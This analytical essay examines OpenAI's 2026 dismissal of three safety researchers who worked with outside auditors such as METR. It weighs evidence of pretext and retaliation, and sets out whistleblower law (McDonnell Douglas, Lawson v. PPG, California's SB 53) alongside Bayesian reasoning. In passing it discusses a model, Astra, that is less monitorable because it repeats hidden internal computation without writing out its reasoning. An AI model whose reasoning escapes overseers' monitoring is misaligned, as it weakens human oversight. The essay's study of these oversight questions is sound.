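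Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical point of contact for METR. Someone in that role has to answer an auditor's questions well enough for the audit to succeed, without revealing what the company wants to keep secret. If the company and the auditor disagree about how much the auditor should see, almost any helpful answer could later look like a breach.

### The dismissals of autumn 2026

OpenAI fired Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang about three weeks after Blumenthal's letter. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in and also studied how well overseers can monitor a model's written reasoning. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, ran tests for misaligned behaviour. Wang helped lead the programme that writes safety cases, and had earlier led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute. Korbak and colleagues credit her with the term "pacing",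 which became known through Pacing the Frontier, a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees.

In its first statement, OpenAI accused the three of mishandling sensitive information "outside established company procedures". The company also said it had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Forlini reports that OpenAI said this pattern included several violations of clear policies, but that it did not specify the violations or link them to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

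The three gave different accounts of the reasons. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety called him to a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though he wrote that talking to METR was his job.

Wang said OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, and that the department never finished doing so.

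Balesni wrote that the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. The accusation against him seems to have involved material he had shared. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the letter's defence that he was doing "cross-company work" on keeping AI systems monitorable and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

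Korbak and colleagues published their letter on October 8, addressed to the OpenAI board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They denied being the source of a September 1 article in The Information about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model, and said they had followed the working norms of the time. They also asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable and to honour its commitment to let outside auditors work inside the company.

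OpenAI responded the next day that "a thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). ABC News reports that the company denied retaliation, saying that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and added that it could not do its work without a high degree of trust.

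Later in October, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through the encrypted messaging app Signal. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) described them as having fought to keep the workings of AI systems visible and to let outsiders examine them.

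Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on October 29. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they wrote that OpenAI had reportedly checked the three researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. The lawmakers asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They requested answers by November 13, but individual members of Congress cannot compel a company to answer a letter, and OpenAI is not known to have answered publicly.

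### Whether OpenAI enforced its rules selectively

The most obvious reason for suspicion is that all three were safety researchers. If safety researchers made up 5% of OpenAI's staff, three rule-breakers picked at random from the whole company would all be safety researchers only once in 8,000 times. But investigators don't pick people at random. After the article about Astra appeared, anyone looking for its source would have started with employees who understood the technique and talked to outsiders. Korbak had worked on Astra and had contact with METR, so an honest investigation would have reached him quickly, and his close colleagues soon after.

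The timing is also ambiguous. Korbak lost his job weeks after Senator Blumenthal's letter cited one of his public posts as a source for OpenAI's admission that GPT-6 Astra was "less monitorable" than earlier models. An executive annoyed by the letter could have blamed Korbak for it. But OpenAI had made the admission itself when it launched the model on September 3, and an investigation prompted by the September 1 article would also have ended around the time he lost his job.

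The Signal chats are the best reason to believe that there was some breach. Most companies would object if employees discussed work with an outsider through a private app that deleted the record, and OpenAI's policy lists unauthorized channels as misconduct whatever the messages contain. But the deletion setting is weak evidence of a leak. Suppose that 5% of employees with outside contacts leak secrets, and that 90% of the leakers use disappearing messages, as do 30% of the others. The chance that an employee with that setting has leaked is:

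(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Many people turn on disappearing messages for privacy, or so that a hacker who gets into their phone will find less. Sutskever also sent his memo about Altman by disappearing email. Because of the setting, OpenAI may be unable to show what the researchers told Greenblatt, and the researchers may be unable to show that they told him nothing secret.

Even if the texts existed, the two sides could disagree about whether discussing Astra's monitoring problem had revealed a secret method. By September 9 Blumenthal was asking OpenAI about "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth", terms for designs in which a model repeats internal calculations without writing them out, so the general idea was already public. Whether the researchers revealed a secret would depend on when they sent their messages, how much detail they gave, and what OpenAI had authorized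 them to discuss. Authorization matters because Greenblatt's organization had received information for the Hugging Face investigation.

Wang's case should be the easiest to check. If her account is right, OpenAI has her dated request to remove the access, and its logs would show whether she opened the executive's email after she stopped needing it. If she didn't, firing her for the IT department's error would be harsh enough to suggest another motive. If she did, the dismissal would be easier to defend. OpenAI has not said whether she opened the email, and she has not published the request.

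All three cases lack evidence about other employees. It is not known how many of them used Signal to talk to outsiders, how many kept access they no longer needed, or whose phones OpenAI asked to see. If OpenAI examined only safety researchers' phones, it could have found such breaches only among them. The charge of selective enforcement would be much weaker if OpenAI examined the phones of everyone who knew the Astra technique and fired every person who had used disappearing messages.

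Some facts are evidence against a general campaign to punish dissent. Hundreds of employees signed the petition, and OpenAI is not known to have fired any of them for it. The House letter, citing The New York Times, also says that two employees had warned executives months before the break-in that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to Constantin. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast for the models to ship on time. Nobody has reported that OpenAI punished those two, although their names are not public. The three differed from most of these critics because they worked with outside safety experts, which gave them more opportunities to break a rule and gave leadership more reason to worry about them.

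The evidence fits both a security investigation that found real breaches and one that OpenAI pursued harder because of who the suspects were. The investigation is less likely to have been purely a pretext, because OpenAI did have a leak to investigate and the reported chats would worry most security departments. The company's nervousness is also understandable because an OpenAI engineer was arrested that autumn, accused of bugging an executive meeting room. But a company can sincerely worry about leaks and still punish its critics more harshly than other employees, as the Atomic Energy Commission did with Oppenheimer.

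OpenAI could answer much of this without revealing any secret by stating which written rule each of the three broke, when it adopted that rule, and how many other people it had disciplined under it. It may have kept quiet to protect the former employees' privacy or because its lawyers expected a lawsuit. Privacy is now the weaker reason, since the three have discussed the accusations publicly.

### Fear among the remaining staff

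Dismissals can also have what lawyers call a chilling effect, where fear of punishment stops people who were never accused of anything from saying things they are allowed to say. Korbak and others claim that their former colleagues had become afraid to work in ways that were normal a week earlier, and that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is". Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

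This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent reasons. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of her own habits are dangerous, so she will probably give up some that are perfectly safe. Suppose she speaks with outside evaluators 50 times a year and thinks each conversation carries a 0.2% chance of costing her the job. That adds up to about 9.5% a year:

1 − 0.998^50 ≈ 9.5%

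She might reasonably cut the conversations to ten, which would lower the risk to 2%, but the evaluators would lose four-fifths of what she used to tell them. A published rule about which conversations need approval could restore most of those conversations without weakening security much.

Complaints of this kind at OpenAI predate the 2026 dismissals. Kokotajlo, who had already left the company, told Fortune (2024) that there had been a chilling effect on publishing research about the risks of AGI. OpenAI did not respond to that claim. Because he had left and was describing pressure over publications, his remark does not show that firing Aschenbrenner and Izmailov caused the problem. It does suggest that some of the caution the letter describes may have been there already.

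The best evidence of whether the dismissals made staff afraid to raise concerns would come from records that only OpenAI holds. Its compliance department tracks every concern it receives, so it could compare the months before and after the dismissals. A fall in the total would be hard to interpret alone, because employees may have had less to complain about. Suppose safety staff raised 40 concerns in the six months before and 20 in the six months after, while the rest of the company went from 100 to 90. If concerns from safety staff had also fallen by 10%, there would have been 36, so about 16 are missing. Fear would be a plausible explanation, and a more convincing one if a much larger share of the remaining reports were anonymous.

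Outsiders can look for other signs, such as safety researchers at OpenAI publishing fewer papers with outside co-authors, declining invitations they used to accept, or leaving in greater numbers. METR and Apollo would notice if their contacts answered more slowly and vaguely. Each sign could have another cause, such as a busy launch schedule or a new rule about outside work. Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic over the same months would help, although Anthropic has had its own public disputes with safety staff.

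So far the evidence is mixed. The letter is based on what colleagues told or showed its authors, who have an interest in the conclusion but were also people frightened colleagues might confide in. Insiders still spoke to Axios about unreleased models in November, so the dismissals had not frightened everyone into silence. But employees who no longer feel safe objecting openly would also be expected to give anonymous interviews. A drop in signed internal criticism together with a rise in anonymous press reports would be stronger evidence of fear than either change alone.

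The letter predicted that OpenAI would use the dismissals to restrict outside auditors. OpenAI did not end such work altogether, since it began a pilot for outside assessors in November. But the pilot limits Apollo's conversations with staff. After a dispute about how Korbak spoke to METR, a security department could defend those limits as a way to prevent misunderstandings. They also mean that a safety researcher who wants to tell an assessor about a problem must either be on the approved list or let her employer know that she is talking.

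## How to tell a justified restriction from a pretext

An executive who shuts a safety researcher out of a project because he is tired of her objections will rarely write that down, so directors, judges and journalists have to infer his reason from what he did. Courts have done this for decades in disputes over dismissals, and the signs they look for also apply to access restrictions. A sign is evidence of pretext only if it appears more often when security is a pretext than when it is the real reason, and most signs appear fairly often in both cases.

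### Who else kept access

The best comparison is between the critic who lost access and people who posed the same risk but had not objected. If a project's owner says he removed a reviewer because she works from home, but two other remote reviewers who had not objected keep their access, her remote work can't be the whole reason.

A badly chosen comparison can mislead. An engineer and a reviewer may be equally likely to leak, but a need-to-know rule treats them differently by design, because the engineer can't do his job without the files. It is fairer to compare the reviewer with someone else who reads the material without building anything, such as a lawyer or another reviewer, though a small project may have no such person. A project's owner can also exclude the whole safety team. Comparing the team's critics with its other members would then show no difference in treatment, even though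 the owner has escaped all of the team's scrutiny.

If many people have asked for access, an observer can check whether known objectors were refused more often than similar colleagues who never objected. Suppose an owner refuses six of eight objectors and three of twelve such colleagues. If objecting made no difference, objectors would receive at least six of the nine refusals only about 4% of the time. The pattern would be suspicious, though the objectors may have asked for more sensitive files.

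### Timing

A restriction imposed a few days after an objection looks more suspicious than one planned months earlier. Under California's SB 497, a 2023 bill that took effect in 2024 (text on LegiPlex), courts presume retaliation if an employer dismisses or otherwise punishes a worker within 90 days of certain protected acts. The employer can rebut the presumption.

An employer can also act against an employee before an objection it expects. Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, alleges that the company fired him in September 2025 ahead of a safety presentation he was due to give its leaders, according to Bloomberg Government's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026). He also says he had complained repeatedly before then, so a court could consider how close the firing was to both his earlier complaints and the planned presentation.

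Restrictions often follow objections by coincidence, however. If a company revises its access lists every three months and a reviewer objects on a random day, the chance that a revision follows within 30 days is about one in three. Companies also tend to tighten access before a launch, when reviewers have the most to object to. And an employee who expects trouble may file a complaint first, hoping for legal protection.

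How long a company waits to punish a breach after learning of it can also help show whether the punishment is a pretext. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner about six months after he shared the document it called a leak, according to Mowshowitz, and he wrote to the board in the meantime. The delay would suggest that something else prompted the dismissal if OpenAI had known about the document all along, but it means little if OpenAI found the document only during a later investigation.

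### Procedure and stated reasons

Companies usually have a routine, sometimes unwritten, for changing an access list. If the list's owner skips it for one person, by removing her without telling the security team or cancelling a review halfway, the owner needs an explanation. A suspected leak can be a good one, because warning a suspect gives her time to delete messages. Following the routine doesn't prove good faith, since an executive can complete every form and still be acting against a critic.

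A reason written down before a dispute is unlikely to have been invented for it. If a project's owner removes a reviewer in May, a note from March is good evidence in the owner's favor if it limits the project to people who run its training code because the method would fit on one page and could easily leak. SB 53, California's 2025 law on advanced AI, has a similar safeguard for published safety documents. A developer may redact trade secrets or security details, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). SB 53 doesn't require such a record for access lists, but a board could demand one.

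Courts are also suspicious when an employer changes its stated reason. Aschenbrenner says that human resources first called his memo's concern about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive, and that the company later gave a leak as its official reason for firing him. But these could be two separate complaints about two documents. An employer may also honestly change its explanation as an investigation turns up new facts.

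A stated reason is stronger evidence if later facts could have contradicted it. A vague reason can stay the same whatever those facts are. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI told *The Wall Street Journal* that the three researchers it fired in 2026 had violated its policies on "accessing and handling sensitive company information". That description would fit almost any breach, so repeating it would do little to show that the firings were justified.

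### Narrower limits and control of the list

An owner can often limit the risk of a leak without excluding a critic, for instance by giving her the test results but not the training method. If she proposed such an arrangement in writing and he refused it without explanation, the security reason looks weaker. It looks weaker still if he had accepted the same arrangement for someone else.

These alternatives look easier in hindsight than they were. People who understand both the results and the method have to spend days separating them, and a mistake could reveal the secret. A busy owner may refuse for that reason alone. This would be unintended exclusion, and giving the owner staff to do the work would fix it.

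Control of the access list is the weakest sign of a pretext. It gives an executive the opportunity to exclude a critic, but most project owners control their own lists, and most of them probably don't plan to exclude anyone for criticizing them. Such control is a better reason to change how access is decided than to accuse anyone of abusing it.

Approval by an independent person is more informative because it counts in the company's favour. A security officer who doesn't report to the owner and who approved the restriction before any dispute had no obvious reason to want the critic gone. Her approval is weaker evidence if she relied entirely on the owner's description of the risk, as NASA's senior reviewers relied on the project groups.

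### The three steps of McDonnell Douglas

American courts usually test an employer's reason with a method from the Supreme Court's *McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green* (1973). Percy Green, a Black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker in a general layoff in 1964. He said the company's decisions were racist, and as part of a protest he stalled his car on a road to the plant at rush hour. A year later the company advertised for mechanics, and when Green applied, it turned him down because of the protests.

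The Court divided the proof into three steps. First, the worker must show facts that suggest discrimination if left unexplained. Green had to show that he belonged to a racial minority, that he applied and was qualified, that the company rejected him, and that it kept looking for people with his qualifications. Second, the employer must state a legitimate reason, and the Court accepted Green's part in the protest as one. Third, the worker can try to show that this reason was a pretext.

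For the last step, the justices thought it would be "especially relevant" if the company had kept or rehired white employees who did something comparably serious to it. They also listed the company's earlier treatment of Green, its reaction to his lawful protests, and its general record with minority workers. They warned that general statistics might not be enough to show why a company turned down a particular applicant. Green lost when a lower court reconsidered his case.

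Courts later adapted the method to retaliation cases, where the worker first shows that she did something the law protects, that the employer then acted against her, and that the two were connected.

The method is weaker when motives are mixed, because it requires the court to find the one true reason for a decision. Suppose a company sincerely objects to a researcher's use of a private messaging app and also wants to be rid of her criticism. Because the objection is sincere, she can't easily prove that it was a pretext.

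### The burden of proof in Lawson v. PPG

*Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes, Inc* (Kruger, 2022), a California Supreme Court decision, explains the state's different rule for whistleblowers. Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG in Lowe's hardware stores. He said his supervisor ordered him to tint slow-selling paint to shades no customer had asked for, so that Lowe's would have to sell it at a discount and PPG would not have to buy it back. Lawson refused and complained twice to the company's ethics hotline. PPG eventually stopped the practice but left the supervisor in charge of him.

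Lawson had also missed many of his sales targets, and PPG had put him on a plan to improve. Some months later the supervisor and the supervisor's boss recommended firing him, and PPG did. A federal judge applied the three steps and ruled for the company before trial, because Lawson lacked evidence that PPG was using his poor performance as a pretext.

The California court held that this was the wrong test. Under a state law from 2003, the employee has to show that retaliation was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the decision. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision for legitimate, independent reasons even if she had not blown the whistle. The employee can therefore win even if the employer's stated reason was sincere, but she has to prove that it also intended to retaliate.

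PPG argued that this would send too many weak claims to trial. Kruger answered that employers can still end a case early if they have strong enough proof that they would have acted anyway, and that PPG should take any complaint about the standard to the legislature. She did not decide whether PPG had retaliated against Lawson.

The two tests differ in who bears the risk of missing evidence. Under *McDonnell Douglas*, a researcher who can't find out how her employer treated other rule-breakers will probably lose. Under the California rule, once she has shown that her report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove that it would have fired her anyway. The most convincing proof would be that it fired other people for the same breach, and the employer already has those records.

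### Whom SB 53 protects

The rule in *Lawson* helps only employees who made a protected disclosure, which is a report for which the employer may not punish them. California's general whistleblower law covers reports of suspected violations of law. Many AI dangers involve no violation of law, so SB 53 added protection for some reports of danger, with the same two-stage burden of proof.

SB 53 gives this added protection to "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include harmful theft of model weights and deaths caused by a loss of control. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds the definition of covered employees unclear. A court could read it broadly enough to include everyone who works on information security, or narrowly enough to leave out part of the safety team.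 Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who was eligible.

A covered employee may report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. She may also report that the company violated SB 53's transparency rules. In either case, she needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports. The Institute worries that the high threshold will discourage people from reporting, because nobody can calculate in advance how many deaths a new kind of risk would cause.

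A covered employee can report to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or correct the problem. "Federal authority" has no definition, and the Institute thinks it may exclude members of Congress. OpenAI's policy expressly includes Congress.

SB 53 does not protect an employee who tells an outside evaluator such as METR or Apollo Research about a danger, because these are private organizations. Charlie Bullock, who works on US policy at the Institute, wrote after OpenAI's dismissals in 2026 that he knew of no law protecting such disclosures and that there probably shouldn't be one. Nolan quotes him as adding that this did not make the dismissals right, and that he had no firm opinion on them yet.

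A good argument for Bullock's view is that if employees could lawfully send secrets to any group that called itself a safety organization, a spy could set one up to obtain them. But the Institute points out that the state offices receiving these reports still need expert help to judge them. A legislature could address both concerns by certifying a few evaluators, setting security rules for them, and protecting only disclosures made to them.

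If a company has assigned an employee to talk to an evaluator, she can argue that she was following instructions. Whistleblower law does not strengthen that defence, which depends on what her managers authorized.

Trade secrets complicate even reports to officials. The general California law, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, exempts employers' rules that protect trade secrets and action against employees who break them. SB 53's section for covered employees has no such exception and forbids AI developers to adopt any rule or contract that prevents a protected report. A 2016 federal law also gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. A researcher therefore takes much less legal risk by sending a secret document to the attorney general than to a friend at a safety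 nonprofit.

### Why quiet exclusion is harder to challenge

A dismissal has a date, a decision-maker and an obvious harm to the employee, but all three may be unclear when someone is removed from an access list. California courts generally require that a punishment materially affect the terms, conditions or privileges of a job, a standard the state's Supreme Court set in *Yanowitz v. L'Oreal* in 2005. A reviewer who loses one project but keeps her pay, title and other work might not meet that standard. Her case would be stronger if reviewing that project was her main duty, or if the removal was one of a series of slights, which a court may consider together.

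An employee who claims retaliation must also have reported something first. If an executive left her off the access list from the start, she may have no protected disclosure to cite. SB 53's ban on rules that prevent disclosure probably doesn't help her, because a rule that limits what she can learn doesn't forbid her to report what she knows.

Another part of SB 53 may be more useful. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company's framework promises that its safety reviewers will see complete test results, an executive who withholds them breaks that promise, whatever his motive. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and the general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports one to the state. The fine for retaliating against a whistleblower is at most $10,000, although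 the whistleblower can also sue for damages. The requirement to comply is less useful when a company's framework promises little about its reviewers.

These large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Directors must receive the reports and the company's responses at least once a quarter (Greenberg Traurig, *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, 2025). A director who is accused in a report does not receive it. This lets critics reach the board without going through an executive who controls what it hears. But if only a dozen people knew the facts in a report, the company may be able to guess who wrote it.

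A court can also issue an order before trial if it finds reasonable cause to believe that retaliation occurred. In deciding, the judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees. The order could keep a dismissed researcher in her job while the case continues, but it can't stop a company from disciplining her for something unrelated to her report. The two sides would then have to argue early in the case over whether the breach was really unrelated.

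### Complaints about security clearances

US law protects government employees from retaliation through their security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board hearing federal employees' appeals could not review the substance of a clearance decision. President Obama forbade agencies in 2012 to use clearances to punish whistleblowers, and Congress passed a similar ban in 2014. The 2014 law was more favorable to employers than California's. An agency could defend itself by showing that it would more likely than not have acted anyway, and reviewers had to give "utmost deference" to its view of the threat to national security. The ban also concerned a person's general eligibility for access to secrets, so it may not cover removal from a single project's list.

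The Daily Beast reported in February 2018 that an unpublished review had examined 190 cases of alleged retaliation at six intelligence agencies. The agencies had found in the employee's favour in only one case, after 742 days. The cases included other kinds of alleged retaliation besides the loss of a security clearance.

The agencies ruled for the employee in one of 190 complaints, or about 0.5%, but the share that were justified could be higher because the agencies were judging their own conduct and retaliation is hard for even an honest investigator to prove. They would have missed 37 justified complaints if 20% of the 190 were justified, and about one if only 1% were. The figure is consistent with either rate, so it is better evidence of an employee's chance of winning than of how often employers retaliate.

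No comparable figures exist for AI companies. SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized totals of covered employees' reports every year starting in January 2027, but these will not include exclusions that nobody reported.

### A worked example

An observer can use Bayes' rule to combine several signs. She starts with the odds that a restriction is a pretext. For each piece of evidence, she multiplies the odds by the probability of seeing that evidence if the restriction is a pretext, divided by the probability of seeing it if the restriction isn't.

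In March, a company's security committee, which does not report to the project's owner, approves a plan to shorten the project's access list. In May, a safety reviewer objects to the launch date, and two weeks later the owner removes her from the list. Another reviewer with the same duties and security record, who had not objected, keeps his access.

Before looking at the details, the observer puts the odds of pretext at 1 to 4. She expects such unequal treatment in 60% of pretexts and 15% of other restrictions, a ratio of 4 to 1. She expects the suspicious timing in 80% and 40% respectively, or 2 to 1, and independent approval beforehand in 20% and 60%, or 1 to 3.

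| Evidence | Ratio for pretext | Odds of pretext afterwards | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| A similar colleague keeps access | 4 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| The removal follows an objection | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Independent approval came first | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | 40% |

An observer who didn't know about the committee's approval would have thought the owner was probably using a pretext. Once she knows about it, she should think he probably wasn't, but a 40% chance that he was is still enough reason to ask him why he kept the other reviewer.

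Multiplying is correct only if the signs are independent, and here they aren't. If the company had already decided in March to shorten the list, a removal in May is less surprising, so the timing should count for less than 2 to 1. If it counts for nothing, the final odds are 1 to 3, or 25%. The objection could also have led the security team to look at the reviewer's habits and find a real problem. The timing and the unequal treatment would then share one innocent cause, and counting both in full would exaggerate the case against the owner.

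The starting odds matter just as much. With the same three signs, an observer who began at 5% would end at about 12%, and one who began at 50% would end at 73%. A company's executives and its critics can therefore honestly disagree about the same evidence. They would do better to argue about which records could change both sides' estimates than about the final number.

A 40% chance of pretext would not be enough for the reviewer under *McDonnell Douglas*, which requires her to show that pretext is more likely than not. Under *Lawson*, she can also rely on mixed motives. If there is a further 15% chance that the owner had a sincere security reason but also wanted to punish her, the chance that retaliation contributed is 55%, and the company would have to prove that it would have removed her anyway. This assumes that she had made a protected report and that a court would treat the removal as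 a punishment.

### The signs in the real cases

In the table below, "yes" means the known facts show that the sign is present, and "no" means they show that it is absent. "Disputed" means that witnesses disagree, or that some facts suggest the sign is present and others suggest it is absent. The last column shows whether the person whose decisions the critic questioned controlled the access or the punishment.

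| Case | Critics treated worse | Followed a dispute | Procedure skipped | Reason late or changed | Narrower limit possible | Criticized person in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA surveillance programme, 2001–04 | Disputed | No at first | Yes | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Interrogation review, 2002 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Disputed | Yes | Yes |
| Oppenheimer's clearance, 1953–54 | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
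| Google's Dragonfly meeting, 2017 | Disputed | Yes | Disputed | None given | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's board, 2022–23 | Unknown | Unknown | Disputed | None given | Yes | Yes |
| Google dismissals, 2019 | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Aschenbrenner's dismissal, 2024 | Disputed | Yes | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI dismissals, 2026 | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Disputed | Unknown | Unknown |

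Counting the "yes" entries would be misleading. Many are in the last column, on control of access, which is common in honest cases too. The column on unequal treatment would be the most informative, but it has no clear answer for any case. Even in the surveillance programme, where the numbers of people with access are public, the lawyers whom the White House first kept out were not yet known critics.

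The three dismissal cases have the most unknowns. The outcomes are public, but the employers hold the evidence of how they decided. The government cases look worse partly because investigators had access to the files and chose those cases because something had already gone wrong. So a row full of unknowns doesn't show that a company behaved better than the Atomic Energy Commission did.

Some of these gaps could still be filled. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in autumn 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks from its models, according to Nolan. Investigators could request access records if they were relevant to the inquiry. A director could ask, without a subpoena, who else had done what the dismissed employee did, what happened to them, who approved the decision, and when that person first learned of the breach.
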